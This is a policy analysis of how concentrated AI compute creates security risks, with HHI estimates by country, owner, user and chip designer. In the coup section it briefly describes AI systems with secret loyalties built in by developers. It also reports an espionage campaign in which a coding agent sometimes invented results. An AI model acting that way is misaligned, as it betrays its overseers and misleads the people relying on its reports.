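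Renting can be much faster. SK Telecom added 512 H200s to its cluster within days, and Anthropic leased the whole of Colossus 1. But a party can't rely on finding spare chips when it needs them, especially in large numbers. Sevilla finds in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for AI output appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply it. A customer that loses access after a quarrel with one cloud company can go to another, but if the US government orders all American companies to drop a customer, most of the world's capacity is closed to it at once.

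Computing power can't be stored like oil, so a reserve has to consist of working chips, or of less important work that can be stopped to free some up. Anthropic rents from several providers and would lose less than a quarter of its compute if it lost Colossus 1. It could move essential work elsewhere and postpone the rest. A public agency with a single provider and no chips of its own couldn't do this, and in Britain it would face a gap of about 31 months if it had to build its own capacity.

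The agency could close the gap by owning just enough chips for its essential work. New chips that last three years would cover the 31 months in Britain but not the 39 months in Germany.

A long notice period before access ends protects tenants, including dangerous ones. A tenant with 90 days' notice could complete a pretraining run like that of A.X K1, though not the whole four-month project. An owner who discovers that a customer is building a weapon would want to end the customer's access at once.

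### A thought experiment: a monopoly on codebreaking

Quantum computers, which calculate using the behaviour of matter at very small scales, show how the length of a monopoly can differ from the length of its effects. Much of today's encryption relies on problems that ordinary computers can't solve in a reasonable time, such as finding the prime factors of a very large number. In 1994 Peter Shor found a method that would let a large enough quantum computer find those factors. Scholten, Williams and colleagues (2024) judged in *Assessing the Benefits and Risks of Quantum Computers* that existing and near-future machines were far too limited to do this. They considered the risk substantial if quantum computers grow faster than organisations can switch to encryption that resists them, and smaller if organisations have time to switch first.

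Suppose one state secretly has such a machine, and no other state will have one for five years. A rival government finishes changing its encryption after three years. Until then, the state can read the rival's messages as they are sent. For the last two years it still has a monopoly on the machine, but it cannot read the rival's new messages, so the monopoly is worth little against that target. If a third state built its own machine after one year, the monopoly would end early, but the rival would be worse off because two states could then read its messages.

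Changing the encryption does not protect messages that the state has already recorded. Suppose some of the rival's secrets, such as the names of its informants, stay sensitive for ten years. A message containing such a secret, sent just before the change in year three, is worth decrypting until year thirteen.

Even brief access to the machine could do lasting damage. If the machine takes a day to break one key, a party with a month's access can break thirty, and would presumably choose the thirty that protect the most valuable recordings. *Exploring fair access to quantum computing* (Lane and Vermaas, 2025) lists this among the reasons for restricting who gets time on such machines, since careless allocation could let the wrong people decrypt strategically sensitive communications.

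The rival can't count on any notice, because the state has strong reasons to keep the machine secret. To protect information that stays sensitive for ten years, the rival would have to finish changing its encryption ten years before the machine exists.

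## When concentrated access becomes a security risk: the arguments and objections

AI compute is a less extreme case of concentrated access than a codebreaking machine that one state keeps to itself for five years, because compute has several large holders and a lead in it shrinks within months. Concentrated access to it could still do harm in four ways. First, a state with far more compute than its rivals could gain military or intelligence capabilities that they can't match in time. Second, whoever controls a chokepoint in the supply could cut off the people who depend on it. Third, a small group with sole use of the strongest AI systems could seize power in its own country. Fourth, an enemy could destroy much of the supply by attacking a few sites.

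### Exclusive advantage

The argument about a dangerous military lead has four premises:

1. Large amounts of compute give a state military or intelligence capabilities.
2. The state can direct the compute to that purpose.
3. Its rivals can't match those capabilities for some time.
4. That time is long enough to gain something lasting.

The best evidence for the first premise comes from cyber operations. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. A group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state used the company's coding agent against about thirty organisations, and the agent did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work. Only a few of the intrusions succeeded, and the operators had to check the agent's reports because it sometimes invented results.

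Operations like this don't need much compute, however. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre found in early 2026 that a full attempt on a simulated company network cost about £65. A country far behind in chips can afford thousands of attempts at that price, so the leader's advantage must come mainly from better models rather than more copies.

Evidence for other military uses is thinner. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) conjecture in *Superintelligence Strategy* that advanced AI might one day find hidden submarines, locate mobile missile launchers or make missile defence good enough to stop retaliation. They distinguish "subnuclear dominance", which leaves nuclear deterrence intact, from a "strategic monopoly", which would leave rivals at one state's mercy.

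The second premise is easy to overlook. The US government may have jurisdiction over about four-fifths of AI compute, but companies use nearly all of it. To gain an exclusive advantage, the government would have to rent or requisition the chips. A US congressional commission has proposed something similar, a "Manhattan Project" for AI. Hendrycks and colleagues expect that such a project would use emergency production powers to channel chips into a single compound.

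How long would rivals need to catch up? Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that in 2025 the United States had about 75% of the world's advanced AI clusters and China 14%. Rivals can also make up for missing chips with better methods. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a study for the research organisation RAND, report that the compute needed for a language model to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that rate still holds and China has access to the better methods, then even with no new chips it could do what the United States could do at the start after

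8 × log₂(75 ÷ 14) ≈ 19 months.

If China's stock of chips also grew 2.6-fold a year, the world's recent rate, it would need about 10 months. That may be optimistic, since China made only 1% to 4% as many AI chips as the United States in 2025. Both time estimates are for a fixed capability, and the overall lead could last longer.

Ten to nineteen months is plenty of time to steal secrets or disable a power grid, but probably too little to build and deploy a network of submarine detectors. Hendrycks and colleagues think a state could need far less time if AI systems took over AI research and each generation quickly built a better one. The first state to start this process might then stay ahead for years or indefinitely. Much of the disagreement about exclusive advantage is about whether this would happen. If it wouldn't, a state would need months of exclusive access to gain an intelligence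 advantage and years to change the military balance.

Rivals may also intervene before a project succeeds. Hendrycks and colleagues expect them to sabotage any project that seems close to a strategic monopoly, first by hacking and, as a last resort, by bombing the data centre. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence. It only works if rivals can find the project and distinguish it from a data centre that runs chatbots, so Hendrycks and colleagues recommend inspections. A state that hid its project well could still get months of exclusive access.

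### Denial

In 2018 the United States left the nuclear agreement with Iran and reimposed sanctions, many of them on foreign companies that might have no presence there. The sanctions had force largely because so much of the world's finance runs through American institutions. Farrell and Newman (2019) call this "weaponized interdependence". *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner, 2020) defines it as a condition in which an actor can exploit its position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage over others.

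Farrell and Newman observe that large networks tend to develop hubs, which have far more connections than other members. A state can use a hub to gather information, which they call the panopticon effect, or to cut others off, which they call the chokepoint effect. To do either, it needs jurisdiction over the hub and domestic institutions that let it give the necessary orders. In financial messaging, the system through which banks arrange transfers, the United States and its allies together had both, so they could spy on adversaries and exclude them as long as they agreed with each other. On the internet, the United States could make companies hand over data without asking its allies, but it had no institutions for ordering those companies to cut other countries off.

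The United States has both the jurisdiction and the institutions to restrict access to compute. US companies run most of the world's AI cloud regions, and export law lets the government order companies to deny access. It used this power in June 2026, when an order led Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models worldwide. The US government needs its allies' consent even less in cloud computing than it did in finance, but it does need their consent further up the supply chain, for instance to keep Dutch lithography machines away from China.

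Liberal theorists of international relations such as Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye make the standard objection that dependence in such networks is usually mutual, and that unequal networks become more balanced as others fill the gaps. The United States does depend on ASML in the Netherlands and TSMC in Taiwan. But refusing to supply new equipment takes years to do its full harm, while closing a cloud account does harm immediately, so the cloud company's government has far more leverage in a short dispute.

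Gaps in the network can eventually be filled, but a new data centre takes years to build, so a threat to close accounts is strongest in the first two or three years. After that, the only threat left may be to withhold chips.

Countries that host data centres might gain some of this power too. Phillips-Robins and colleagues compare them to members of the oil cartel OPEC, and suggest that taking even a single-digit share of world compute offline would do real harm. However, compute supply is growing much faster than oil supply, which weakens the comparison. At 2.6-fold growth a year, new capacity would replace a loss of 5% of the world total in about three weeks. Users of the lost sites could suffer for much longer, because spare capacity is scarce.

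A firm or a state can deny others access to computing power without using the chips itself. It only has to block the victim's access for longer than the victim's reserves last, which could be days for an agency with a single provider and no backup.

### Seizing power at home

Would-be dictators have always needed soldiers to hold the streets and officials to run the ministries, and a coup fails if enough of them refuse. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove this check by doing the work of people who might refuse. They worry about AI systems openly loyal to a leader, systems with secret loyalties built in by their developers, and a small group having exclusive access to capabilities useful in a coup, such as hacking and strategic planning.

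Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that automation would also make rulers in existing autocracies less dependent on skilled workers and the army. Economic growth needs skilled workers, who may demand political rights, and an effective army can become a rival centre of power. They add that AI surveillance would make it cheaper to watch everyone else.

One objection is that armies and police forces still consist of people. But a group that could monitor its opponents and disrupt their communications might need far fewer supporters than past coups did. Nobody has carried out such a coup, so the argument rests on the history of ordinary coups and on forecasts about AI.

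A second objection is that no single group has sole use of the strongest systems. Several companies have more than a million H100-equivalents each, and open-weight models match the best closed ones in cyber capabilities after six or seven months. This is a good reason to doubt that a firm could seize power on its own. If it rented its chips, it would also have to hide its plans from the chips' owners, who could shut them off. A head of government is in a better position, because that person might command the security services, have access to special military versions of AI models and be able to give orders to data-centre operators. Developers also use new models internally before releasing them, so a small group of insiders normally has sole use of each new model for a few months.

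The danger depends on who else in the same country has comparable systems, and on whether a court, a legislature or an independent operator can stop the group from using its system. The group's share of world compute hardly matters. A cloud with 4,000 chips, about the size of Abu Dhabi's government system, has less than 0.1% of the world's stock but could run about a hundred copies of a large model, since one copy may need only a few dozen chips.

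The group would probably need months of exclusive access to prepare, though the takeover itself might last only days. To stay in power, it would need control of the chips for years, but after the takeover it could keep that control by seizing them or changing the law.

### Attacks on data centres

In early March 2026, at the start of the war with Iran, Iranian drones hit several Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) quotes Amazon as saying that the strikes damaged the buildings and cut the power, and that water used against fires did further harm in some cases. *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres* (Geo News, 2026) reports that two data centres in the UAE were damaged. Six months later Amazon announced that it could not recover data held only in one of its three UAE zones,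 and its Bahrain region was effectively offline.

By August, Iran and the United States had struck at least five data centres in the Gulf region, according to Egypt Independent's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026). One was an Iranian site struck by the United States, and in July Iran hit Amazon in Bahrain again. Hall also mentions attacks in Russia and Ukraine in *Why Data Centers Have Become Military Targets* (2026).

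The argument from fragility is that when a few sites hold much of the world's compute, an enemy can cheaply destroy a large part of it and the owners can't quickly replace it. The Gulf strikes are good evidence that attacks are cheap and repairs slow, but weaker evidence that concentration attracts attacks. Iran justified its July strike by citing Amazon's work for US military intelligence, and its Revolutionary Guards had published a list of 29 targets in the region that included Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palantir sites. Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) blames the US decision to use the region's data centres for military purposes. If either explanation is right, a small American site with military customers could be a target too.

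Most of Amazon's customers resumed operations in other regions by restoring backups or copying data they could still reach. They could do this because Amazon has many regions. Concentrated ownership can therefore make users safer if the owner's sites are spread out, while a country whose many small companies all rent space in one building would be very exposed.

A leading AI developer would find it harder to move. Phillips-Robins and colleagues note that Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together appear to have less computing power than the New Carlisle campus in Indiana, which held up to half of Anthropic's compute in early 2026. Cheap drones launched from abroad cannot reach New Carlisle, but hackers and saboteurs could.

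Owners can't do much to protect the buildings. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre against hypersonic missiles, and that putting a very large one deep underground could take three to five times as long as a standard build. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* reports that the UAE is considering underground data centres anyway. If that multiplier applied to the UAE's usual build time of 22 months, a very large site would take about five and a half to nine years. Smaller sites would be easier to build underground. The price of $100 million in war cover in the Gulf has also risen nineteen-fold to $5 million, by one estimate.

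Hendrycks and colleagues see this vulnerability as useful because the threat of sabotage discourages states from seeking a monopoly. But such attacks may not stay limited to dangerous projects. In the Gulf war, Iran attacked commercial cloud services, and the United States attacked an Iranian data centre in return.

Unlike with the other three dangers, the attacker doesn't need to control any compute. A strike takes minutes, but the damage in the Gulf has already lasted months.

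### The case for keeping compute concentrated

Wide access also has dangers. If any well-funded group could buy a large cluster, terrorists might eventually train or run a model that helps them design a pathogen, and no government would know. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want governments to treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium. States have kept nuclear weapons rare partly by controlling the material that is hardest to make, and advanced chips are also physical objects that are hard to make and can be counted.

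Under their plan, sellers would need a licence that names the chips and the recipient, and owners would report every resale or move. Inspectors would visit data centres, and tamper-evident cameras would confirm between visits that the chips were still there. A chip can also estimate its location to within tens or hundreds of kilometres by measuring how long signals take to reach several known points, and it could shut down if it left the permitted country or missed a periodic authorisation. These measures are much easier to apply to a few large owners than to thousands of small ones.

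Their plan would leave advanced AI with several major powers, and they oppose a single project that tries to dominate the rest. They argue that even rivals would have reasons to cooperate, as the United States and Russia did when the United States helped secure nuclear material in Russia after the Soviet collapse.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues favour some concentration for a different reason. They argue that a clear lead for democracies would reduce the pressure to cut corners on safety, since a developer with a close rival has less time for testing. But Hendrycks and colleagues think a large lead would provoke sabotage. Both effects are plausible, and which is larger probably depends on whether the rival thinks the leader intends to use its advantage against it.

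Gupta and Reddie (2026), in *The LLM Mirage*, object that controls on compute ration access by wealth and alliances rather than by evidence of danger. Large firms can afford the paperwork and secure buildings, while small laboratories often can't. The companies that own the infrastructure also gain influence over the rules, because regulators depend on them for information. Relying on a few owners for oversight gives the regulator fewer firms to watch, but has the drawback that each of them is more powerful.

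The arguments for wide and narrow access conflict less if only a few parties have access but many share the power to block particular uses. For example, a data centre might need approval from several independent bodies before running a dangerous job. This would make a coup harder without giving anyone else the dangerous capability.

### Does compute track capability?

Both sides assume that more compute means more capable AI. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a correlation of over 95% between the compute used to make a model and its scores on standard tests, and note that performance has improved predictably with compute over fifteen orders of magnitude. A trend over such a wide range is a strong reason to think compute matters, but it is a much weaker guide to how two models compare when their compute differs by a factor of three. SK Telecom's second model did better than its first with less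 computation.

The amount of computing needed for a given capability also keeps falling. A 2023 US executive order set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations for training a model. At the speed SK Telecom planned for, 1,500 H100s would need about five and a half years to perform that many operations. If requirements halve every eight months, three years later the same chips could produce an equally capable model in about three months. Uranium is different in this respect, because the amount needed for a bomb doesn't shrink like this. Governments can't easily stop better methods from spreading. As Brass-Gershovich and colleagues explain, these methods exist in people's heads and conversations as well as in files, so they are harder to protect than a finished model.

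Open-weight models let people skip the training altogether. In July 2026 the British and American government testing institutes compared Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with leading closed models. Woodward and Rogoyski give the results:

| Test | Kimi K3 | Strongest closed models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flaws in a browser engine exploited to run any code, out of 41 | 0 | 20 on average |
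| Average progress through a 32-step attack on a simulated network | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
| Full attacks completed in ten attempts | 1 | 6 or 7 |

The closed models were tested with their safeguards switched off, so ordinary customers would get less help from them than the tests measured. Even so, the gap between closed and open-weight models was large on the hardest tasks. That gap may already be smaller, since another open-weight model, GLM 5.3, has built working attacks on Firefox. A success rate of one in ten is also enough for an attacker who can keep trying.

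Gupta and Reddie's main criticism is that many dangerous systems don't need much compute. Ukraine's military uses models about a thousand times smaller than the smallest language models, on small Nvidia computers with roughly a fourteenth of the power of an H200. Models trained on a Chinese dataset called Zhousidun pick out radar and missile components on American and allied destroyers. Limits on large clusters would not affect either. Gupta and Reddie would rather regulate systems by their capabilities and intended use, which they propose to measure with regularly updated tests. These tests would catch dangers that a compute threshold misses, but they take place only after someone has built the system, and a terrorist group won't submit to them voluntarily.

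This evidence weakens the non-proliferation argument most, because that argument depends on the absolute amount of compute a dangerous capability requires, and that amount is falling. Controls on chips can delay the spread of a capability, perhaps by years for the most demanding ones, but can't prevent it permanently. The argument about exclusive advantage depends on how much compute a state has relative to others. Better methods also help the state with the most chips, so it can stay ahead even as each of its capabilities spreads. The argument about denial hardly depends on the premise, because a cut-off can harm a hospital that runs its software in the cloud whether or not the cloud provider could train a leading model.

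### Which risk dominates

The table gives a judgement of the main risk for each type of controller, depending on how long it holds a large share of AI compute. A firm or state that expects to lose control of the chips within days can do little with them except cut off other users. An alliance usually needs longer than that to agree on a cut-off, so in the short run an attack on its shared sites is the greater risk. "Proliferation" means the spread of dangerous capabilities to people whom nobody supervises.

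| Who controls the compute | Days | Months | Years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One firm | Denial to customers | Seizure of power at home | Lasting power beyond the state's oversight |
| One state | Denial to foreign users | Exclusive advantage in intelligence and cyberattack | Exclusive military advantage |
| An alliance | Attack on shared sites | Denial to outsiders or to a weaker member | Exclusive advantage over non-members |
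| Many separate holders | Proliferation: misuse of models already public | Proliferation: training of specialised weapons | Proliferation: capabilities that once needed large clusters |

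## Measuring concentration at one moment: what to count and which index to use

A firm, a state or an alliance can hold a large share of AI compute, and the dangers differ in each case, so anyone measuring concentration must first decide which kind of holder to count. The choice greatly affects the measured share. One country hosts about 75% of AI compute, five companies own 71%, and the five leading AI developers together probably use less than half.

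### Concentration ratio, HHI and effective number

The concentration ratio is the combined share of the largest few holders. For the five largest owners of AI compute, it is 71%. The ratio is easy to understand, but it does not show how the share is divided among the five. It would be 71% whether each owner had 14.2% or one had 67% and the other four had 1% each.

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) separates these cases by squaring each holder's percentage share before adding:

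HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Five equal owners with 71% between them contribute 1,008 points, while the lopsided five contribute 4,493. The index is 10,000 when one holder has everything and close to 0 when there are thousands of tiny holders. A holder with 1% adds only one point, so the index is still usable when data on small holders are poor.

Dividing 10,000 by the HHI gives the effective number of holders, which is the number of equal-sized holders that would produce the same index. For example, an HHI of 2,500 corresponds to four equal holders.

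### Shares by host country

The usual figures by host country come from *Trends in AI Supercomputers*. Its researchers searched company announcements, supercomputer rankings and records of AI models for systems with at least 1% of the performance of the world's leading system at the time. They removed duplicates, doubtful entries and systems that were only planned, which left 470. In March 2025 the United States had about 75% of the combined performance and China 15%, so

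HHI = 75² + 15² = 5,850,

or about 1.7 equal holders. The other 10% would add at most 100 points, and it adds less than that because several countries share it.

These percentages count 16-bit operations. The dataset also gives totals in H100-equivalents, which use a chip's 8-bit speed if it has one. The United States has 850,000 H100-equivalents, China 110,000 and the European Union 50,000. The American lead over China is about five to one in 16-bit operations and nearly eight to one in H100-equivalents, probably because more of the Chinese systems use chips without 8-bit arithmetic. Such a chip counts as only half an H100 even if it matches the H100's 16-bit speed.

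Epoch AI's newer estimate from customs data, with 72% in the United States and 10% in China, gives an HHI of about 5,300, or the equivalent of 1.9 equal holders. The two methods have little in common, so their close agreement on the American share is reassuring, though they agree less well on China's.

### How Epoch AI estimates ownership

No public register lists who owns AI chips. Epoch AI therefore starts from chip companies' revenue. Nvidia publishes its revenue but usually not the number of chips it sells, so Epoch AI divides the revenue among chip types and uses average prices to work out how many of each it sold.

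The next step is to allocate the chips to buyers. Nvidia has said several times that its largest cloud customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue, and financial analysts have estimated how that half divides. For 2025, Epoch AI estimated that Microsoft accounted for 21% of the revenue, Meta for about 13%, and Amazon and Google for about 9% each. It checks such shares against the companies' reported spending on equipment and buildings. Epoch AI raised Meta's share from the analysts' estimate of 11% because the lower figure would have meant that Nvidia's products made up a shrinking part of Meta's spending in a year when AI was driving that spending up.

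Large buyers also get discounts, so each of their dollars buys more chips. If hyperscalers account for a fraction *h* of the market and pay a fraction *d* less than everyone else, they get

(1 − *hd*) ÷ (1 − *d*)

times as many chips per dollar as the average price would suggest. With *h* at one half and *d* between 5% and 10%, that is 3% to 6% more.

Epoch AI uses power capacity to estimate how many chips CoreWeave holds. At the end of 2024, CoreWeave disclosed 250,000 GPUs and 360 megawatts of capacity. A year later it disclosed only its power capacity, 850 megawatts. Epoch AI converted the added megawatts into chips using Nvidia's sales mix and arrived at about 852,000 H100-equivalents, including some not yet installed. At ordinary rental prices, the installed chips would have earned about $4.9 billion in 2025, compared with CoreWeave's actual revenue of $5.1 billion.

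For chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves, the designer counts as the owner. Epoch AI then converts everything to H100-equivalents and runs the calculation thousands of times, with different plausible values for the uncertain inputs each time. It reports the median and a range that contains 90% of the results. *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) gives a range of 3.1 to 4.5 million H100-equivalents for Google's own chips. Epoch AI points out that an error in Nvidia's total sales would move two owners' estimates in the same direction. Their ranges can therefore overlap even when it is fairly clear who has more.

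The method doesn't track which country the chips are in or who uses them, so a chip that Anthropic rents from Amazon counts as Amazon's. It also counts chips as soon as the designer books the sale, which can be months before they run in a data centre.

Epoch AI at first left smuggled chips out of the Chinese total and now shows them as a separate category. Chinese customers officially own just over 5% of the world's roughly 20 million H100-equivalents. Smuggled chips amount to an estimated 300,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents, which are already in the world total under other owners. Counting them as Chinese would raise China's share to between 7% and 13%. This may explain much of the gap between China's 5% share by ownership and its 10% to 15% share by host country.

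### The HHI for owners

Epoch AI currently estimates that the five hyperscalers owned 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025. The estimate in an earlier issue of its newsletter was about two-thirds, so revising the model can evidently change the result by several percentage points.

Google has about 25% and Meta, with 2.3 million H100-equivalents, about 11.5%. That leaves 34.5% for Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle together. The HHI depends on how these three divide it, but only within limits. It is lowest if they have equal shares:

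25² + 4 × 11.5² = 1,154.

The total is highest if one of them has the largest possible share. None can exceed Google's 25%, and none should have less than the 4.3% held by CoreWeave, probably the sixth-largest owner. With shares of 25%, 5.2% and 4.3%, the total for the five hyperscalers is about 1,430.

All other owners have 29%. Within this group, CoreWeave and xAI together add 26 points to the HHI. If nobody else in the group is larger than CoreWeave, which has 4.3%, the whole group adds at most 4.3 × 29, or about 125 points. The HHI for owners is therefore between about 1,180 and 1,550, equivalent to 6.5 to 8.5 equal holders. It is probably in the lower half of that range, because Microsoft is well short of Google's total in Epoch AI's figures, even though it buys far more from Nvidia than Amazon or Oracle does.

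### Users and suppliers

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives estimates for five developers at the end of 2025:

| Developer | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
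| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The five developers' chips add up to 6.1 million. Their share depends on how many of the 20 million chips sold were already running. If installation takes three months, about 16 million were running, according to Epoch AI, and the five developers had 38% of them. If it takes six months, only about 12 million were running, and their share was 51%. So the five developers probably used less than half of the running chips, unless installation usually takes about six months or longer.

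With 16 million as the total, the five contribute about 330 points to the HHI. Nobody has counted the other users. If none of them has more than SpaceXAI, they add at most 240 points, so the index is between 330 and 560, the same concentration as 18 to 30 users of equal size. Meta's recommendation systems may exceed that limit, since they could use as much compute as its AI laboratory, but counting them as a separate user would add only about 40 points.

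Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) excludes the compute Microsoft used to run OpenAI's models from OpenAI's total. But it includes the compute behind Amazon, Google and Microsoft's sales of Anthropic's models in Anthropic's total, because Anthropic pays for it. Whether this kind of compute is counted changes a developer's total by 10% to 25%.

Voronoi's *Ranked*, a chart of AI chip sales, lists suppliers' shipments for the last quarter of 2025. Nvidia shipped 2.96 million H100-equivalents, Google 976,000, AMD 226,000, Amazon 221,000 and Huawei 132,000. The HHI is about 4,820, equivalent to 2.1 suppliers of equal size. These figures cover one quarter's new chips, not the whole stock, and omit a few smaller designers. If we count by manufacturer instead of designer, and assume TSMC makes all the listed chips except Huawei's, TSMC's share is 97% and the HHI is above 9,400.

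| Holder counted | Largest shares | HHI | Equal holders |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Host country, March 2025 | United States 75%, China 15% | 5,850 | 1.7 |
| Owner, end of 2025 | Five hyperscalers 71% | 1,180–1,550 | 6.5–8.5 |
| User, end of 2025 | Five developers 38% | 330–560 | 18–30 |
| Chip designer, late 2025 | Nvidia 66%, Google 22% | 4,820 | 2.1 |

Which row is relevant depends on the danger. Shares by user are relevant to the danger that one company will use its AI systems to seize power, since an owner that has rented out its chips can't run its own models on them. Shares by owner are more useful for judging whether a cloud company could cut off its customers, and shares by designer for judging whether a company could refuse to sell new chips. None of the rows helps much with physical attacks, which need a count by site. The largest data centre in March 2026, Amazon's at New Carlisle,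 had less than 5% of the world's compute, so the HHI by site was below 500, however few companies owned the sites.

### Allies as many holders or as one

Suppose the United States and the European Union agree to act as one on AI compute. The EU has about 5% of the performance in the 2025 dataset. When two holders with shares *a* and *b* merge, the index replaces *a*² + *b*² with (*a* + *b*)², so it rises by 2*ab*. With the US share at 75%, the rise is 2 × 75 × 5 = 750 points.

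| How allies are counted | HHI | Equal holders |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Every state separately | about 5,850 | 1.7 |
| United States and EU as one | about 6,625 | 1.5 |
| Every state except China as one | 7,450 | 1.3 |

The last row is an upper limit, because some of the remaining countries aren't American allies. No chips change hands from one row to the next. The HHI changes because it treats each holder as making its own decisions, and a bloc is counted as a single holder.

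Whether to count a bloc as one holder depends on which decisions its members take together. China would be right to count the United States and its allies as one if it expected them to pool their chips in a war. A German ministry that wants to know whether Washington could cut off its access to computing power should count them separately, and should also consider that an American company may operate data centres in Germany.

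The same thing happens with companies. The five hyperscalers, CoreWeave and xAI own about 78% of AI compute. Counted as seven independent companies, they give an HHI of well under 1,550. If a US government order could bind all of them at once, they count as one holder and the index is at least 6,080. I suspect most of the disagreement about whether AI compute is concentrated is about who counts as a separate holder, not about the data.

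### Why antitrust thresholds don't carry over

Competition authorities use the HHI to judge mergers. The US merger guidelines of 2023 call a market highly concentrated above 1,800 points, and presume that a merger in such a market is harmful if it adds more than 100 points. The ownership of AI compute is below the 1,800-point threshold, but its distribution among countries is more than three times that threshold. An alliance between the United States and the EU, treated as a merger, would far exceed the limits for presumed harm.

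Those numbers come from experience with prices. When a market has few sellers, they can charge more easily, and a customer's protection is the ability to buy from somebody else. The owners' HHI may therefore give some indication of the rent a start-up will pay. It is much less useful for judging security, because seven competing owners offer little protection if one government can order all of them to drop the same customer.

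The HHI also measures only relative size. A cluster of 100,000 H100s is about 0.5% of the world's stock, so it adds a negligible quarter of a point to the index. But even at 39% of its 16-bit peak, such a cluster could perform 10²⁶ operations, the reporting threshold in the 2023 executive order, in about a month. A low HHI can even be a bad sign for someone worried about proliferation, since it may mean that many unsupervised groups have clusters of this size.

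A security threshold would need its own evidence, for example on how large a share lets a state deny others access for longer than their reserves last. Nobody seems to have established such a threshold. Until someone does, the HHI is better for comparing two distributions than for declaring either safe.

### Where "ninety percent" comes from

CNAS opens its index of sovereign AI projects with the claim that 90% of the compute needed to develop and deploy frontier AI is in the United States and China. It cites a June 2025 page from Epoch AI, which reports that, as of May 2025, the United States had about 75% of the world's GPU cluster performance and China had 15%. The 90% is the sum of these two shares. Both come from the dataset behind *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, a sample that covers an estimated 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity.

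The claim omits some details from its source. When CNAS updated its index in August 2026, the snapshot was more than a year old, and the world's compute had more than doubled since it was taken. The dataset covers machines that can train large models, and its researchers warn that arithmetic speed is a poor guide to how well a machine runs trained models, so "develop and deploy" claims more than the source supports.

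A sample of 10% to 20% can still be representative, and the researchers argue that theirs broadly is. Their best evidence is that the dataset covered between 10% and 20% of Chinese capacity at the end of every year from 2020 to 2024, about the same as its estimated coverage of the world. The Chinese totals are estimates of 16-bit computing performance published by the market research firm IDC. The researchers also looked for the machines used for the 25 largest AI training runs and found a plausible match for about half, with slightly better results for Chinese models.

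The dataset includes 43% of Meta's reported H100s but under 5% of Google's and none of Apple's, so the paper leaves companies and chip types out of its main analysis and warns that the dataset's shares by chip type are probably not representative. One machine, xAI's Colossus, accounts for about a sixth of all the performance in the dataset, and without it the American share would be 70%.

The table shows how much uneven coverage could distort the country shares. It scales up the sample using coverage of 10% for some countries and 20% for others, the two ends of the coverage range. In the first two rows, coverage of the remaining countries is 15%.

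| Assumed coverage | United States | China | Both together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States 10%, China 20% | 84% | 8% | 93% |
| United States 20%, China 10% | 63% | 25% | 89% |
| Both 20%, other countries 10% | 68% | 14% | 82% |

The American share could be off by about ten points in either direction, which would put the HHI between about 4,700 and 7,100. Errors in the split between the two countries would hardly change their combined share. That share would fall only if the dataset misses more in the rest of the world than in these two countries. This error is the hardest to rule out, because the researchers found no reliable totals to check against for countries other than China.

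The newer customs data suggest that something like this did happen. In those data, the two countries together have 82% of recent AI compute, the same as in the last row of the table, but the American share is larger and the Chinese share smaller. The IDC comparison also suggests that the dataset overstates China's share. At the end of 2024, the dataset covered 20% of Chinese computing performance but only about 11% of the world's chips, judging by chip production. Correcting for that would lower China's share from 15% to about 9%.

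"Between 80% and 90%" would be a safer claim than "ninety percent". The claim should include a date and make clear that it refers to where the machines are, regardless of who uses them.

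## Measuring change and persistence over time

Shares of AI compute have changed a lot in a few years. Some of these changes are well established, but others may partly reflect which machines researchers found.

### How far to trust the trends

The five hyperscalers' share of AI compute rose from 63% in early 2024 to 71% in late 2025. Epoch AI starts this series in 2024 because it has tracked Google's own chips only since 2023, and totals built on less than a year of purchases are unstable. The early 2024 figure is still less certain than the late 2025 one, because Epoch AI had limited evidence on how many Nvidia chips most hyperscalers bought before 2024, or Oracle before 2025, and those chips are part of the early stock. The share probably did rise, but the size of the rise could be off by several percentage points.

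The next few points in the series will also need careful interpretation, because Epoch AI (2026) plans to revisit its rule of crediting every TPU to Google now that outside customers such as Anthropic are going to buy some.

The combined share of all other owners fell from 37% to 29%, but they kept buying chips. If the world's stock tripled each year, theirs grew more than fivefold in those 21 months, which matters more for proliferation than their falling share.

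The private sector's rise from 40% of AI supercomputer capacity in 2019 to 80% in 2025 is better supported. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* finds the shift across its whole dataset, and the most likely bias would understate the private share, since governments publish more about their machines than companies do. In 2019 the fastest AI supercomputer was Summit, at a US government laboratory. By March 2025 the largest known public machine, El Capitan, had 22% of the performance of xAI's Colossus. But these figures track ownership, not access, and a public agency can still rent private chips. They also don't show how many companies own the private 80%.

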